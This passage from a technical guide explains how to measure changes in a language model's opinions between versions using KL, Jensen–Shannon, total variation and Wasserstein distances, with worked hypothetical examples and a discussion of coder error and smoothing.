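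Even with the labels hidden, a version can be recognisable by its style. If an update makes replies longer and adds headings, embeddings may separate old replies from new ones by length and layout alone. The tester should read some replies from any cluster that comes almost entirely from one version and check that they share an opinion and not just a layout. The tester should also fix the number of clusters before computing the divergence, since trying several numbers and keeping the most striking result would defeat the purpose of sorting blind.

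### What sorting can hide

Sorting both versions' answers into categories by the same rule can reduce KL, JS and TV or leave them unchanged, but cannot increase them. This is the *data-processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory. With total variation, for example, if one answer becomes more common and another in the same category becomes less common, the two changes offset each other.

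Merging answers into broader categories can reduce the measured difference between versions. In the hypothetical e-mail example, versions B to E each have a total variation of 0.20 from version A when the tester keeps the four answers separate. The table shows the total variation after merging the answers into two categories in two different ways.

| Compared with A | Four answers | "Never or rarely" against "sometimes or always" | "Never or always" against "rarely or sometimes" |
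|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| E | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Merging answers by direction hides the loss of extreme answers in E, and merging them by strength hides D's move from "rarely" to "sometimes". A divergence of zero therefore means only that the shares of the chosen categories did not change.

The "neutral" category used by Bhatia and colleagues covers both balanced replies and replies that avoid taking a stance, so it could hide a change from one to the other. They examined 500 neutral conversations from one set of training data and found that 62% were refusals or near-refusals, while 38% discussed the question in a balanced way. If an update turned all of those refusals into balanced discussions, users would notice at once, but the three-way distribution would stay the same. Separate categories for refusal and balanced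 discussion would solve this with little extra work.

The inequality applies to the versions' true probabilities, so a divergence estimated from a sample of categorized replies can still, by chance, exceed the true divergence between the full texts.

### KL between full texts

Developers often compute a KL divergence between two versions of a model during training, but over whole texts rather than answers sorted into categories. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method for training models on human preferences, rewards the model for good replies and subtracts a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the version it started from. The penalty stops the new version from moving too far. Bhatia and colleagues think it is probably why PPO barely changed their models' stances.

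To estimate this KL for one prompt, a developer samples replies from the new version and looks up the probability each version gives to every token in them. For each token, the developer takes the log of the new version's probability divided by the old version's. Adding these logs up over each reply and averaging the totals over many replies gives the text-level KL. Training software usually works in natural logarithms, so multiplying the result by 1.44 converts it to bits. The method requires access to both versions' probabilities.

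Because sorting can only reduce KL, the text-level KL is an upper limit on the KL between the sorted answers to the same prompt. The exact relation is:

text-level KL = answer-level KL + average KL between the wordings within each category

The average in the last term uses the new version's category shares as weights. This term can be large even when nothing important has changed. Suppose the category shares stay the same, but the old version opens 10% of its replies with "That's a fair question" and the new version opens 90% that way, whatever answer follows. The text-level KL is at least 0.9 × log₂ 9 + 0.1 × log₂ (1/9) = 2.54 bits, while the answer-level KL is zero. The last term can also reflect changes in meaning, such as a new condition attached to "rarely", so a tester can't dismiss it as style.

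With reasoning models, the gap between text-level and answer-level KL is potentially unlimited. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), Sullivan and Koller study training that rewards a model only for a correct final answer. They define *language drift* as the average KL from human language to the model's reasoning and answers together. They prove that this training allows drift to grow without limit, because the reasoning can become stranger and stranger without lowering the expected reward. They compare models with human language rather than with earlier versions, but the same gap can arise between two versions. If both reach the same conclusions but reason in very different words, their text-level KL is large and their answer-level KL is zero.

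A small text-level KL is more informative, but only if it is very small. If the old version supports a policy in 50% of replies, the new version could still support it in about 68% with a text-level KL of only 0.1 bits. With a KL of 2 bits, an answer that the old version gave 25% of the time could become the new version's only answer. Two bits is not much for a long reply, since it averages only 0.01 bits per token over 200 tokens.

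The limit also applies only to the prompts and settings used to compute it. Developers normally average the KL over their training prompts. This average can be low even if the replies to a few prompts change a lot, and it doesn't limit the change on value questions outside that set. A developer who wants to use the limit should therefore compute the text-level KL on the value questions themselves, at the temperature used to collect the replies.

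### How coder errors shrink a change

Coders make mistakes, and when they make the same mistakes on both versions, real changes look smaller than they are. The simplest case is a coder who errs with probability *e* and spreads the errors evenly over the other *k* − 1 categories. If a category's true share is *p*, the coder correctly keeps *p*(1 − *e*) of it and wrongly adds (1 − *p*) × *e*/(*k* − 1) from the others. The measured share is therefore:

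*e*/(*k* − 1) + *p* × (1 − *ek*/(*k* − 1))

The first part is the same for both versions, so it cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. The second part multiplies every difference, and so the total variation, by 1 − *ek*/(*k* − 1). With three categories and an error rate of 8%, the factor is 1 − 0.08 × 3/2 = 0.88, so a true total variation of 0.20 is measured as 0.176. At an error rate of two-thirds, the coder is guessing at random and the factor is zero, so the tester can't detect any change.

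An error rate of 8% matches the 92% agreement in Bhatia and colleagues' check, but that check covered only 100 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 4% to 15%, so the measured value could be anywhere between about 0.155 and 0.188. The two authors also seem to have checked GPT-4o's output instead of labelling the replies without seeing it, and people tend to accept a plausible label they have already seen. In Kaplan's check, two reviewers, one of them an AI assistant, labelled up to 60 replies without seeing the coder's labels. The coder agreed with them on 96% of the replies that took a clear position.

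Reporting the measured total variation alongside the error rate is safer than dividing the total variation by the factor to recover the true value. Dividing works only if errors are even, and they seldom are, since a coder is more likely to confuse "support" with "neutral" than with "oppose". It also magnifies the sampling noise.

In Kaplan's results, the model that sorted medical answers into harmful and safe labelled every correct answer as safe but only 77% of the harmful ones as harmful. This uneven error shrinks any difference in the share of harmful answers to 77% of its true size. By this count, the version trained entirely on harmful advice gave 54% harmful answers with its reasoning turned off. If the same error rate held for its answers, the true figure would be about 70%.

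Kaplan argues that a coder's biases cancel if they are the same for both versions, and supports this with the fact that two samples from one version showed no difference. A constant bias won't create a change, but as the formula shows, it can still shrink one. Comparing a version with itself can't detect this problem, because a coder that labelled every reply "neutral" would pass that test and still miss every change between versions. Kaplan does accept that a change entirely within the coder's blind spots would go unnoticed.

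The coder's biases may also differ between versions, because an update can change how easy the replies are to code. Suppose both versions support a policy in 60% of replies, but the new one adds so many caveats that the coder marks a sixth of its supportive replies "neutral". Measured support then falls from 60% to 50%, which gives a total variation of 0.10 even though the model's opinion hasn't changed. Testers should therefore have people label a blind sample from each version and report the coder's error rate for each.

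### Changing the coder

If the tester changes coders between measurements, a version's replies can appear to change even when they are identical. Suppose one version's true shares are 0.50 support, 0.30 neutral and 0.20 oppose. A perfect coder reports those shares. A second coder who reads a fifth of the supportive replies as neutral reports 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, a total variation distance of 0.10 from the first result.

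Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest how large this effect could be for good coders. They had both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro code 25,000 replies, and the two chose the same label for 93.38%. They conclude that their results don't depend on the choice of coder, which is plausible when one coder handles every version. But if GPT-4o had coded the old version and Gemini the new one, disagreements on the remaining 6.62% of replies could have produced a total variation of up to 0.066 by themselves. The effect would be that large only if all the disagreements pushed in the same direction, and it would vanish if they balanced out. The overall agreement rate doesn't show which happened, so a tester comparing coders should report a full table of how often each label from one coder was paired with each label from the other.

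A hosted model used as the coder can change while keeping the same name, and its provider can withdraw it. New instructions or a new team of human coders also amount to a new coder. The best protection is to keep every reply, as Kaplan recommends, and to have the coder label the old replies again whenever new ones arrive. If many of the old replies get different labels this time, the coder has changed. Some disagreement is normal; Kaplan's coder, for example, gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies twice. That figure measures consistency, not accuracy, because a coder that always makes the same mistake would score 100%.

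### Averaging the coder's probabilities

A coder model can return a single label for each reply or, as in the study by Bhatia and colleagues, a probability for each category. Averaging these probabilities uses more information than counting labels, but it combines variation in the evaluated model's answers with the coder's uncertainty about how to classify them.

Averaging a coder's category scores across replies can hide whether the model's answers vary or the coder is unsure how to classify them. Suppose a model gives five replies to a question. If three clearly support a policy and two are clearly neutral, different users get different answers, and the average is 0.6 for support and 0.4 for neutral. The average is the same if all five replies say the same slightly vague thing and the coder, unsure how to classify it, gives each reply 0.6 for support and 0.4 for neutral.

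This can create a false change between versions. If an update makes those five vague replies clearer without altering their position, the coder's probability of support may rise to 1.0, giving a total variation of 0.40 between the averages. Counting labels would give 100% support both times and a divergence of zero. But counting labels can also hide a real change. If the coder's probability of support drops from 0.95 to 0.55, the label stays the same, even though the model's position might have weakened.

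Counted labels are the better main result because they estimate how often users get each kind of answer. The averaged probabilities are a useful second figure, and if the two disagree, the tester should read the replies that the coder found hard to classify. It also helps to report the share of each version's replies for which no category reached a probability of, say, 0.8. If that share changes after an update, part of any difference in the averages probably comes from how clearly the model writes.

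## Measures that ignore the order of the answers

Kullback–Leibler (KL), Jensen–Shannon (JS) and total variation (TV) treat the answers as unordered labels, so swapping "never" and "always" in both distributions would leave all three measures unchanged. All three are *f-divergences*. To compute one, the tester takes the ratio of the two versions' probabilities for each answer, applies a function f to each ratio, and averages the results using one version's probabilities as weights. *On f-Divergences* (2018) writes JS and TV in this form. The choice of f determines how much a change in a rare answer counts compared with the same change in a common one.

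Ignoring order makes sense for a question such as "Which of these four causes most deserves public money?" The answers to the e-mail question have an order, but the calculations below use that question to show what these measures miss.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The formula for the KL divergence from version A to version B is:

KL(A to B) = sum over all answers of A's probability × log₂(A's probability / B's probability)

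For each reply from A, this measure takes the logarithm of how many times more likely A was than B to give it, then averages over A's replies. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits, and a reply twice as likely under A as under B counts as one bit. Answers that A never gives add nothing.

| | 1 never | 2 rarely | 3 sometimes | 4 always | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |
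| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 |
| A × log₂(A/B) | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | −0.158 | 0.242 |
| B × log₂(B/A) | 0 | −0.200 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.275 |

KL(A to B) is therefore 0.24 bits. A single answer can contribute a negative amount, as "always" does here, but the sum is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It has no upper limit.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Kullback and Leibler introduced the measure for the statistical problem of discrimination, which means telling two populations apart. A divergence of 0.24 bits means that each independent reply from A adds, on average, 0.24 bits of evidence that it came from A and not from B. Ten replies add an average of 2.4 bits, which turns even odds into about 5 to 1.

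KL(B to A) is 0.28 bits because it averages over B's replies instead of A's. "Always" appears in 30% of B's replies, three times the rate in A's, so a reply from B gives, on average, slightly more evidence of which version produced it than a reply from A does.

The order of the versions matters far more when one of them never gives an answer that the other does. Version E gives only "rarely" and "sometimes", each half the time. A fifth of A's replies are "never" or "always", and a single one of those rules out E. For each of these answers, the ratio is 0.10 divided by zero, so KL(A to E) is infinite. In the other direction, A gives both of E's answers, each with probability 0.40 instead of 0.50. Each reply from E is therefore 1.25 times as likely under E as under A, so KL(E to A) is log₂ 1.25 = 0.32 bits.

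A new answer causes the same problem in reverse. Suppose an update makes version A refuse a fifth of the time and otherwise answer as before. KL from the old version to the new one is 0.32 bits, but KL from the new version to the old one is infinite because the old version never refused. KL is sensitive to answers that have disappeared when the old version comes first, and to answers that have appeared when the new version does. A tester who wants a figure comparable with the KL penalty in PPO training has to put the new version first.

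Adding the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions gives the *Jeffreys divergence*, which is the same whichever model version comes first. It is still infinite if one version never gives an answer that the other sometimes gives.

### Zero probabilities and smoothing

Zeros are common when testers count replies. An answer that a version gives 2% of the time has about a 13% chance of being missing from a sample of 100 replies, so the estimated KL can be infinite purely by chance. Testers usually address this by *smoothing*, which means adding a small constant to every count before computing the shares. With a constant of 1, E's counts of 0, 50, 50 and 0 become 1, 51, 51 and 1.

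Smoothing gives a finite result, but that result depends largely on the constant added to the counts. The table assumes 100 replies from each version, counts that match the true probabilities exactly, and the same constant for both versions.

| Constant added to each count | KL(A to B) | KL(A to E) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 1.74 |
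| None | 0.24 | Infinite |

The comparison with B barely changes, because B has no zeros. For E, each tenfold cut in the constant adds about 0.6 or 0.7 bits. Although the models are the same in both rows, E seems to have changed about twice as much as B with a constant of 1, and about seven times as much with a constant of 0.01.

The result also depends on the number of replies. If the tester collected 1,000 replies from each version and kept the constant at 1, KL(A to E) would rise from 0.48 to 1.08 bits, because the constant would be a smaller share of the total. Two teams that follow the same smoothing rule but collect different numbers of replies can't compare their results.

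Reading letter probabilities avoids exact zeros, but KL divergence still depends heavily on very small probabilities. If E gave "never" and "always" a probability of 0.001 each, and took the difference equally from the other two answers, KL(A to E) would be 1.07 bits. At 0.00001 each, it would be 2.40 bits. Users would get one of these answers once in 500 replies in the first case and once in 50,000 in the second, so hardly anyone would notice the change, even though it more than doubles the measure.

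Sometimes the order of the comparison removes the problem. When OpenAI's interface left out an answer letter, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave it the smaller of the lowest returned probability and the probability left over. They computed KL from the model to the census. Suppose 10% of people give the missing answer. In that order, a filled-in value of 0.001 changes KL by −0.007 bits and a value of 0.0001 changes it by −0.001, so the choice of value hardly matters. In the opposite order, the same values would add 0.66 and 1.00 bits.

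A tester who needs KL should choose the smoothing constant before seeing the results, then repeat the calculation with a constant ten times smaller. If the two results differ much, the value depends mostly on the constant. An infinite KL still shows that one version gave an answer that the other never gave in the sample. Listing those answers and their counts is more useful than applying smoothing to hide them.

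### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, introduced a class of measures that work even when one distribution has zeros where the other does not. The best known is JS. Instead of comparing the versions with each other, it compares each of them with their midpoint M, the average of the two distributions:

JS(A, B) = ½ KL(A to M) + ½ KL(B to M)

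For A and B, the calculation has three steps:

1. The midpoint is 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20.
2. KL(A to M) is 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.30) + 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.20) = 0.166 − 0.100 = 0.066. KL(B to M) is 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.30) + 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.20) = −0.117 + 0.175 = 0.058.
3. JS is the average of 0.066 and 0.058, which is 0.062 bits.

JS is symmetric because swapping A and B doesn't change it. It also never needs smoothing, because an answer's probability under the midpoint is at least half its probability under either version. No ratio therefore exceeds 2, no logarithm exceeds 1, and JS can't exceed 1 bit. It is zero only when the distributions are equal and reaches its maximum only when they have no answer in common, as *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) sets out.

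The upper limit of 1 also follows from what JS measures. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose version A or B, then shows a judge one reply from the chosen version. The judge doesn't know the result of the toss, which is one bit of information. JS is how much of that bit the judge learns from the reply, on average. An "always" is three times as likely to come from B as from A, and a "rarely" is twice as likely to come from A as from B. The other two answers are equally likely from either version, so the judge learns nothing from them. Averaged over all possible replies, the judge learns 0.062 bits, or about 6% of the one bit.

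JS can also be calculated from *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. JS equals the entropy of the midpoint minus the average entropy of the two versions. For A and B, this is 1.846 − 1.784 = 0.062. If the two distributions are identical, mixing them adds no spread, so JS is zero.

*DISCO* (2025), a paper on evaluating models with fewer test questions, defines JS for any number of models as the average KL from each model to the average of them all. For three versions, the upper limit rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so a three-version JS isn't on the same scale as a two-version one.

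JS values look small even for substantial changes. A fifth of all answers moved between A and B, but JS is only 0.062 on a scale that ends at 1. JS grows roughly with the square of the change, so small changes look even smaller. If only a tenth of all answers had moved from "rarely" to "always", JS would be 0.017, just over a quarter of 0.062. Reading 0.017 as "less than 2% of answers changed" would understate the change by a factor of about six.

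### The divergence and its square root

For A and B, the *Jensen–Shannon distance* (the square root of JS) is √0.062 = 0.25. Moving half as much probability roughly halves the distance, so it is more intuitive than the divergence.

The distance is also a *metric*, whereas the divergence is not. A metric is symmetric, is zero only for equal distributions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Suppose one version of a model always answers "yes", the next answers "yes" and "no" equally often, and the last always answers "no". The divergence is 0.31 for each step but 1 between the first and last versions, which violates the triangle inequality because the two steps add up to only 0.62. The corresponding distances are 0.56, 0.56 and 1, which satisfy it.

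The standard reference for the triangle inequality of the Jensen–Shannon distance is *A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003). The paper proves the inequality for a metric that differs from the Jensen–Shannon distance only by a constant factor, so the proof covers both.

Authors often use the names "Jensen-Shannon divergence" and "Jensen-Shannon distance" interchangeably, and "JSD" can stand for either. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) uses it for the distance. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the divergence, but one of its chart captions calls the plotted values distances. For a single question, the distance is the square root of the divergence, so a divergence of 0.32 corresponds to a distance of 0.57, while a distance of 0.32 corresponds to a divergence of 0.10.

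*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* appears to contain a similar mix-up. It defines its measure as the average JS divergence from several answer distributions to their centre, and gives its maximum as about 0.46 with two possible labels and 0.56 with three. In bits, those maximums would be 0.31 and 0.46. The stated values match the square root of JS computed with natural logarithms. This doesn't affect comparisons within the study, but anyone who compared its results with divergences in bits from another study would overestimate the inconsistency.

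Before comparing JS values from different sources, a tester therefore needs to check whether they are divergences or distances and which logarithm was used. With natural logarithms, the divergence has a maximum of 0.69 instead of 1. Some software, such as the data-mining toolkit ELKI, has separate functions for the divergence and its square root, the distance. If the documentation is unclear, the tester can compute the measure for two distributions with no answer in common. A result of 0.69 means the divergence in natural logarithms, 0.83 means the distance in natural logarithms, and 1 means either measure in base-2 logarithms. If the result is 1, the tester can then compare A with B, which gives 0.06 for the divergence and 0.25 for the distance.

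### Total variation distance

To compute TV, the tester subtracts one version's probabilities from the other's, ignores the signs, adds up the differences and halves the sum:

TV(A, B) = ½ × sum over all answers of |A's probability − B's probability|

For A and B this is ½ × (0 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20. We halve the sum because it counts any probability that moves between answers twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. Some authors omit the ½, which gives a scale from 0 to 2.

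TV is symmetric, ranges from 0 to 1, obeys the triangle inequality and uses no logarithms, so zero probabilities cause no problems. A TV of 0.20 between A and B means that 20 of every 100 replies from A would have to change for the answer shares to match B's. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, equivalently define TV as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, where an event is one answer or any group of answers. A and B differ by 0.20 on "always", and no group of answers gives a larger difference.

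This second definition explains why TV also measures how well a judge can guess which version wrote a reply. In the coin-toss game, the best strategy is to name whichever version gives that reply more often:

- for "always", guess B;
- for "rarely", guess A;
- for "never" or "sometimes", guess either.

The judge is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% of the time, and the difference, 0.20, equals TV. In general, the best guess a person or program can make from the answer categories is right with probability ½ + ½ TV. The judge can only guess at random when TV is 0 and is always right when TV is 1.

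A TV of 0.20 can therefore seem both large and small. A fifth of the answers would have to change for the two versions' distributions to match, but someone who sees only one reply can guess which version wrote it only slightly better than chance. The tester can report both facts, since the first describes the difference across all users and the second describes what a single user could notice.

TV weights every percentage point of change equally. An answer that rises from 1% to 6% adds as much as one that rises from 50% to 55%, although the first has become six times as common. TV gives no extra weight to a rare answer, even when that answer is the one that matters, such as open support for violence.

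### Comparing the four successors

All four hypothetical successors have the same TV from version A, but the other measures rank them differently.

| Version compared with A | KL from A | KL to A | JS | Square root of JS | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: "rarely" to "always" | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.062 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C: "sometimes" to "never" | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.062 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| D: "rarely" to "sometimes" | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.039 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
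| E: no more extreme answers | Infinite | 0.32 | 0.108 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

B and C are mirror images, so they have the same values in every column. D has a lower JS than B because its extra probability went to an answer that was already common. D's move along the scale is also shorter, but that doesn't affect JS. If a fifth of the answers had moved a single step from "sometimes" to "always", JS would be 0.062, the same as for B's two-step move.

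Splitting each measure into the amounts that single answers add makes this clearer.

| Change in one answer's probability | Where it occurs | Added to TV | Added to JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.50 | E | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 to 0 | E | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | D | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| 0.40 to 0.20 | B, C and D | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | B and C | 0.10 | 0.038 |

In E, the two answers that disappeared add 0.100 of the total JS of 0.108, and the two that grew add almost nothing. In the coin-toss game, a reply that contains an answer that disappeared must come from the old version, while an answer that rose from 0.40 to 0.50 leaves the judge nearly as uncertain as before. Because JS is symmetric, an answer that appears for the first time is just as strong evidence for the new version.

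This makes JS a reasonable choice for a tester who worries about lost minority views or entirely new positions. But it is poor at detecting rare but serious answers, because a new answer that makes up 1% of the replies raises JS by only about 0.005, and TV by 0.01. KL from the new version to the old one would be infinite, which is another reason to list the answers that only one version gives.

### How the measures limit one another

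Several inequalities link the three measures, and they help a tester judge what one of them implies about the others. The best known is *Pinsker's inequality*. *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) states it in a form that works for any logarithm, and in bits it becomes:

KL ≥ 2.885 × TV²

A TV of 0.20 therefore requires a KL of at least 2.885 × 0.04 = 0.115 bits. Every KL value in the comparison of the four successors is above this minimum, and the smallest is 0.15, for D. The inequality also means that a small KL guarantees a small TV. If KL is 0.1 bits, TV can't exceed 0.19, whichever order the tester put the two versions in. A small TV doesn't limit KL in the same way, because KL can be infinite at a TV of 0.20 or even 0.001.

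JS can't exceed TV when JS is computed with base-2 logarithms. *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) gives the general version, in which JS is at most TV times log 2, and credits it to Lin. The bound holds because, when both measures are split by answer, an answer that appears or disappears adds the same amount to each, and any other change adds less to JS. The JS values for the four successors range from 0.039 to 0.108, all below the TV of 0.20.

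Pinsker's inequality also provides a lower limit for JS. Each version differs from the midpoint by half the TV between the versions, so applying the inequality to both halves of JS gives:

JS ≥ 0.721 × TV²

When TV is 0.20, JS is between 0.029 and 0.20. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (2014) shows that, for measures of this kind, pairs of distributions with only two or three answers can reach the exact limits. Two versions that answer "yes" with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 have a TV of 0.20 and a JS of 0.029. If two versions each give one shared answer 80% of the time and answers that the other never gives the remaining 20%, their TV and JS are both 0.20.

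Because these limits differ sevenfold, JS and TV can't be converted into each other. If a report gives only a JS of 0.03, readers can't tell whether about 3% or about 20% of the answers changed. Anyone can compute the measure they need if the tester publishes both answer distributions.

The inequalities, which apply to a single question, can also be used to check software. A program that returns a JS above TV has probably returned the square root, and one that returns a KL below 2.885 × TV² has probably used natural logarithms. The check catches only some of these errors. For example, KL(A to B) is 0.167 in natural logarithms, which still passes.

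### What recent studies chose

Recent studies of models' opinions have mostly used bounded measures. Most of these studies compare models with people, so the reasons given for bounded measures don't always apply to a comparison of two model versions.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They used TV for the 18 questions whose answers have no order and a Wasserstein distance, divided by the length of the scale, for the rest. Because their method averages the results over all questions, they required every measure to lie between 0 and 1. KL does not meet this requirement because it can be infinite, and one infinite value would make the whole average infinite.

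Grief-Albert and colleagues computed both TV and Wasserstein for every question and described the two as complementary, because TV ignores the order of the answers and Wasserstein takes it into account. They asked models to imitate Americans answering 59 economic questions from a Pew survey and compared base models, which have had no chat training, with the chat versions built on them. As a reference, they used a uniform distribution, which gives every option the same probability. The base models were closer to the survey than the uniform distribution was in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein, but in only 11 by TV. The base models often gave too much probability to an answer next to the right one, and TV penalizes that as much as giving the excess to a distant answer.

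The same study also used TV to compare the answers one model gave when imitating different groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. This is closer to comparing versions, because both distributions come from a model. For base models, the differences between groups were about 70% as large as among real people, while for chat models they were about twice as large. These ratios are easy to interpret because doubling TV means that twice as much probability has to move, whereas a ratio of JS values has no simple meaning.

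Shankar and colleagues compared five families of models with surveys of 12 Asian countries and territories. They used JS and the *Hellinger distance*, another measure that ignores order and runs from 0 to 1, and added Wasserstein to account for ordered answers. They said using several measures would make the analysis robust, but the measures did not always agree. When they asked Google's Gemma 3 about religion in Sinhala instead of English, the JS between its answers and the Sri Lankan survey's fell from 0.47 to 0.32, while the Hellinger distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.47.

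They took this to mean that some differences in probability are hard to correct. A simpler explanation for part of the contrast is that the Hellinger distance is a square root. The square root of JS would have fallen by about 17%, rather than a third. Choosing a divergence rather than a distance can therefore make an improvement look almost twice as large, so the tester should choose between them before seeing the results.

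*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) uses JS because it is symmetric and compares whole distributions directly. Symmetry is a good reason to use JS when neither distribution has a special role, as with answers to two paraphrases of a question. It is a weaker reason when comparing a model before and after an update, because one version comes first and the tester may care more about new answers than lost ones.

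### When to use each measure

Total variation distance (TV) is the best main measure for most reports on unordered answers. It is easy to interpret, it requires no constant or choice of logarithm, and readers can check it from the published shares with a calculator.

JS is worth adding when the tester wants to detect answers that appear or disappear, such as a new refusal or the loss of a minority position. A high JS relative to TV points to that kind of change. Versions D and E both have a TV of 0.20, but E's JS of 0.108 suggests that some answers have vanished, while D's JS of 0.039 suggests that the model only redistributed its replies among answers it already gave. The square root of JS is better for comparisons that depend on the triangle inequality and for charts in which equal steps should look equal.

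KL suits fewer tasks. A developer who already limits KL during training can compute it on the value questions to see how much of the permitted change went into the answers. It is also the right measure for working out how much evidence each further reply provides. Both work best when the probabilities are read directly from the model and none is close to zero. The tester has to state which version comes first, the base of the logarithm and how zeros are handled, because changing any one of these can change the result more than the update did.

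## Wasserstein distance for ordered answer scales

Changing an answer from "rarely" to "always" is a bigger change than changing it from "rarely" to "sometimes", but total variation (TV) treats the two alike. A fifth of version A's answers changed from "rarely" to "always" in version B and from "rarely" to "sometimes" in version D, so both versions have a TV of 0.20 from version A. The *Wasserstein distance* (W1) also accounts for how far the answers move along the scale.

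Santurkar and colleagues give an example in which everyone in a survey answers "a great deal". One model always gives the next option down, "a fair amount", and another gives the last option, "not at all". TV is 1 for both models, and KL from the survey to either model is infinite, so neither measure shows that the first model is closer to the survey. If the four options are spaced one step apart, W1 is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second.

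### Calculating W1

Each distribution is like a row of piles of earth, with one pile for each answer. Moving earth between piles takes work equal to the amount moved multiplied by the distance. W1 is the least total work needed to turn one row into the other, so some papers call it the earth mover's distance. Between A and B, the plan with the least work moves 0.20 two steps, from "rarely" to "always", so W1 is 0.40 steps.

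The cheapest plan isn't always so easy to spot, but ordered answers allow a shortcut. It uses *cumulative probabilities*, which are the shares of answers at or below each point on the scale. For A and B:

1. Add up A's probabilities from the bottom of the scale, which gives 0.10 at "never", 0.50 at "rarely" and 0.90 at "sometimes".
2. Do the same for B, which gives 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70.
3. Subtract one list from the other and ignore the signs, which leaves 0, 0.20 and 0.20.
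4. Add these differences to get 0.40.

"Always" needs no entry because both totals are 1 there. The shortcut works because each difference is the net probability that has to cross the gap between one answer and the next. At "rarely", A's total is 0.20 higher than B's, so a net 0.20 has to move up into "sometimes" or beyond.

| Compared with A | Crossing "never"/"rarely" | Crossing "rarely"/"sometimes" | Crossing "sometimes"/"always" | W1 in steps | W1 divided by 3 |
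|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.133 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.133 |
| D | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| E | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.067 |

The last column divides W1 by the length of the scale, three steps, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* applies the same formula to a ten-point question about the importance of God. When the Polish model Bielik-11B played American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it answered "5" about 90% of the time, while 37% of the real men answered "10". The sum over the nine gaps, divided by 9, was 0.365, so the model's answers would have to move an average of about 3.3 points (0.365 × 9) to match the men's.

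W1 is symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality and needs no smoothing for zeros. When answers move the same distance along the scale, W1 is proportional to the share that move. But like the other measures, it gives B and C the same value. It also gives D and E the same value, even though D makes the model more permissive and E only removes the extreme answers. JS separates D from E, so it is worth reporting alongside W1.

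A tester who varies the order of the options needs to convert each reply back to its place on the scale before calculating the distance. Suppose half of version B's replies came from a reversed list and a program scored them by letter, with option A as 1 and option D as 4. Version B's apparent distribution would be 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, and its distance from version A would be 0.20 steps instead of 0.40.

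### How W1 relates to total variation

Williams and colleagues point out that TV is a special case of W1. If every answer is one unit away from every other answer, W1 is the share of probability that has to move, which is TV.

On a scale of k answers with equal steps, any probability that moves travels at least one step and at most k − 1 steps. Therefore:

TV ≤ W1 ≤ (k − 1) × TV

With four answer options and a TV of 0.20, W1 must lie between 0.20 and 0.60 steps. D and E are at the lower limit. The upper limit would require a fifth of all answers to move from one end of the scale to the other.

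Dividing W1 by TV gives the average number of steps that the changed answers moved, which is 2 for B and C and 1 for D and E. A tester can then report that a fifth of the answers in B changed, by two steps on average. The inequality also helps check software, because a program that returns a W1 below TV on an equally spaced scale has probably divided by the scale's length.

### Are the steps equal?

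The calculations so far assume that "sometimes" is as far from "always" as "rarely" is from "never". Santurkar and colleagues made the same assumption when they numbered survey options 1, 2, 3 and so on. But the labels only establish an order, and the steps on some scales clearly differ in kind. For example, one Pew question in their data set asks how important it is for gun owners to take certain precautions, with the options "essential", "important but not essential", "not important" and "should not be done". The first three are degrees of importance, but choosing the last means opposing the precaution.

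To use unequal steps, the tester multiplies each cumulative difference by the width of its gap, then adds the results. For the e-mail question, a tester who thinks unlimited reading is a much greater intrusion than reading within limits could put "always" two steps from "sometimes". A tester who thinks the main divide is between exceptional and routine reading could instead put "rarely" two steps from "sometimes". The table gives W1 in steps and, in brackets, as a fraction of the scale's length.

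| Compared with A | Equal steps | "Always" two steps from "sometimes" | "Rarely" two steps from "sometimes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.40 (0.133) | 0.60 (0.150) | 0.60 (0.150) |
| C | 0.40 (0.133) | 0.40 (0.100) | 0.60 (0.150) |
| D | 0.20 (0.067) | 0.20 (0.050) | 0.40 (0.100) |
| E | 0.20 (0.067) | 0.30 (0.075) | 0.20 (0.050) |

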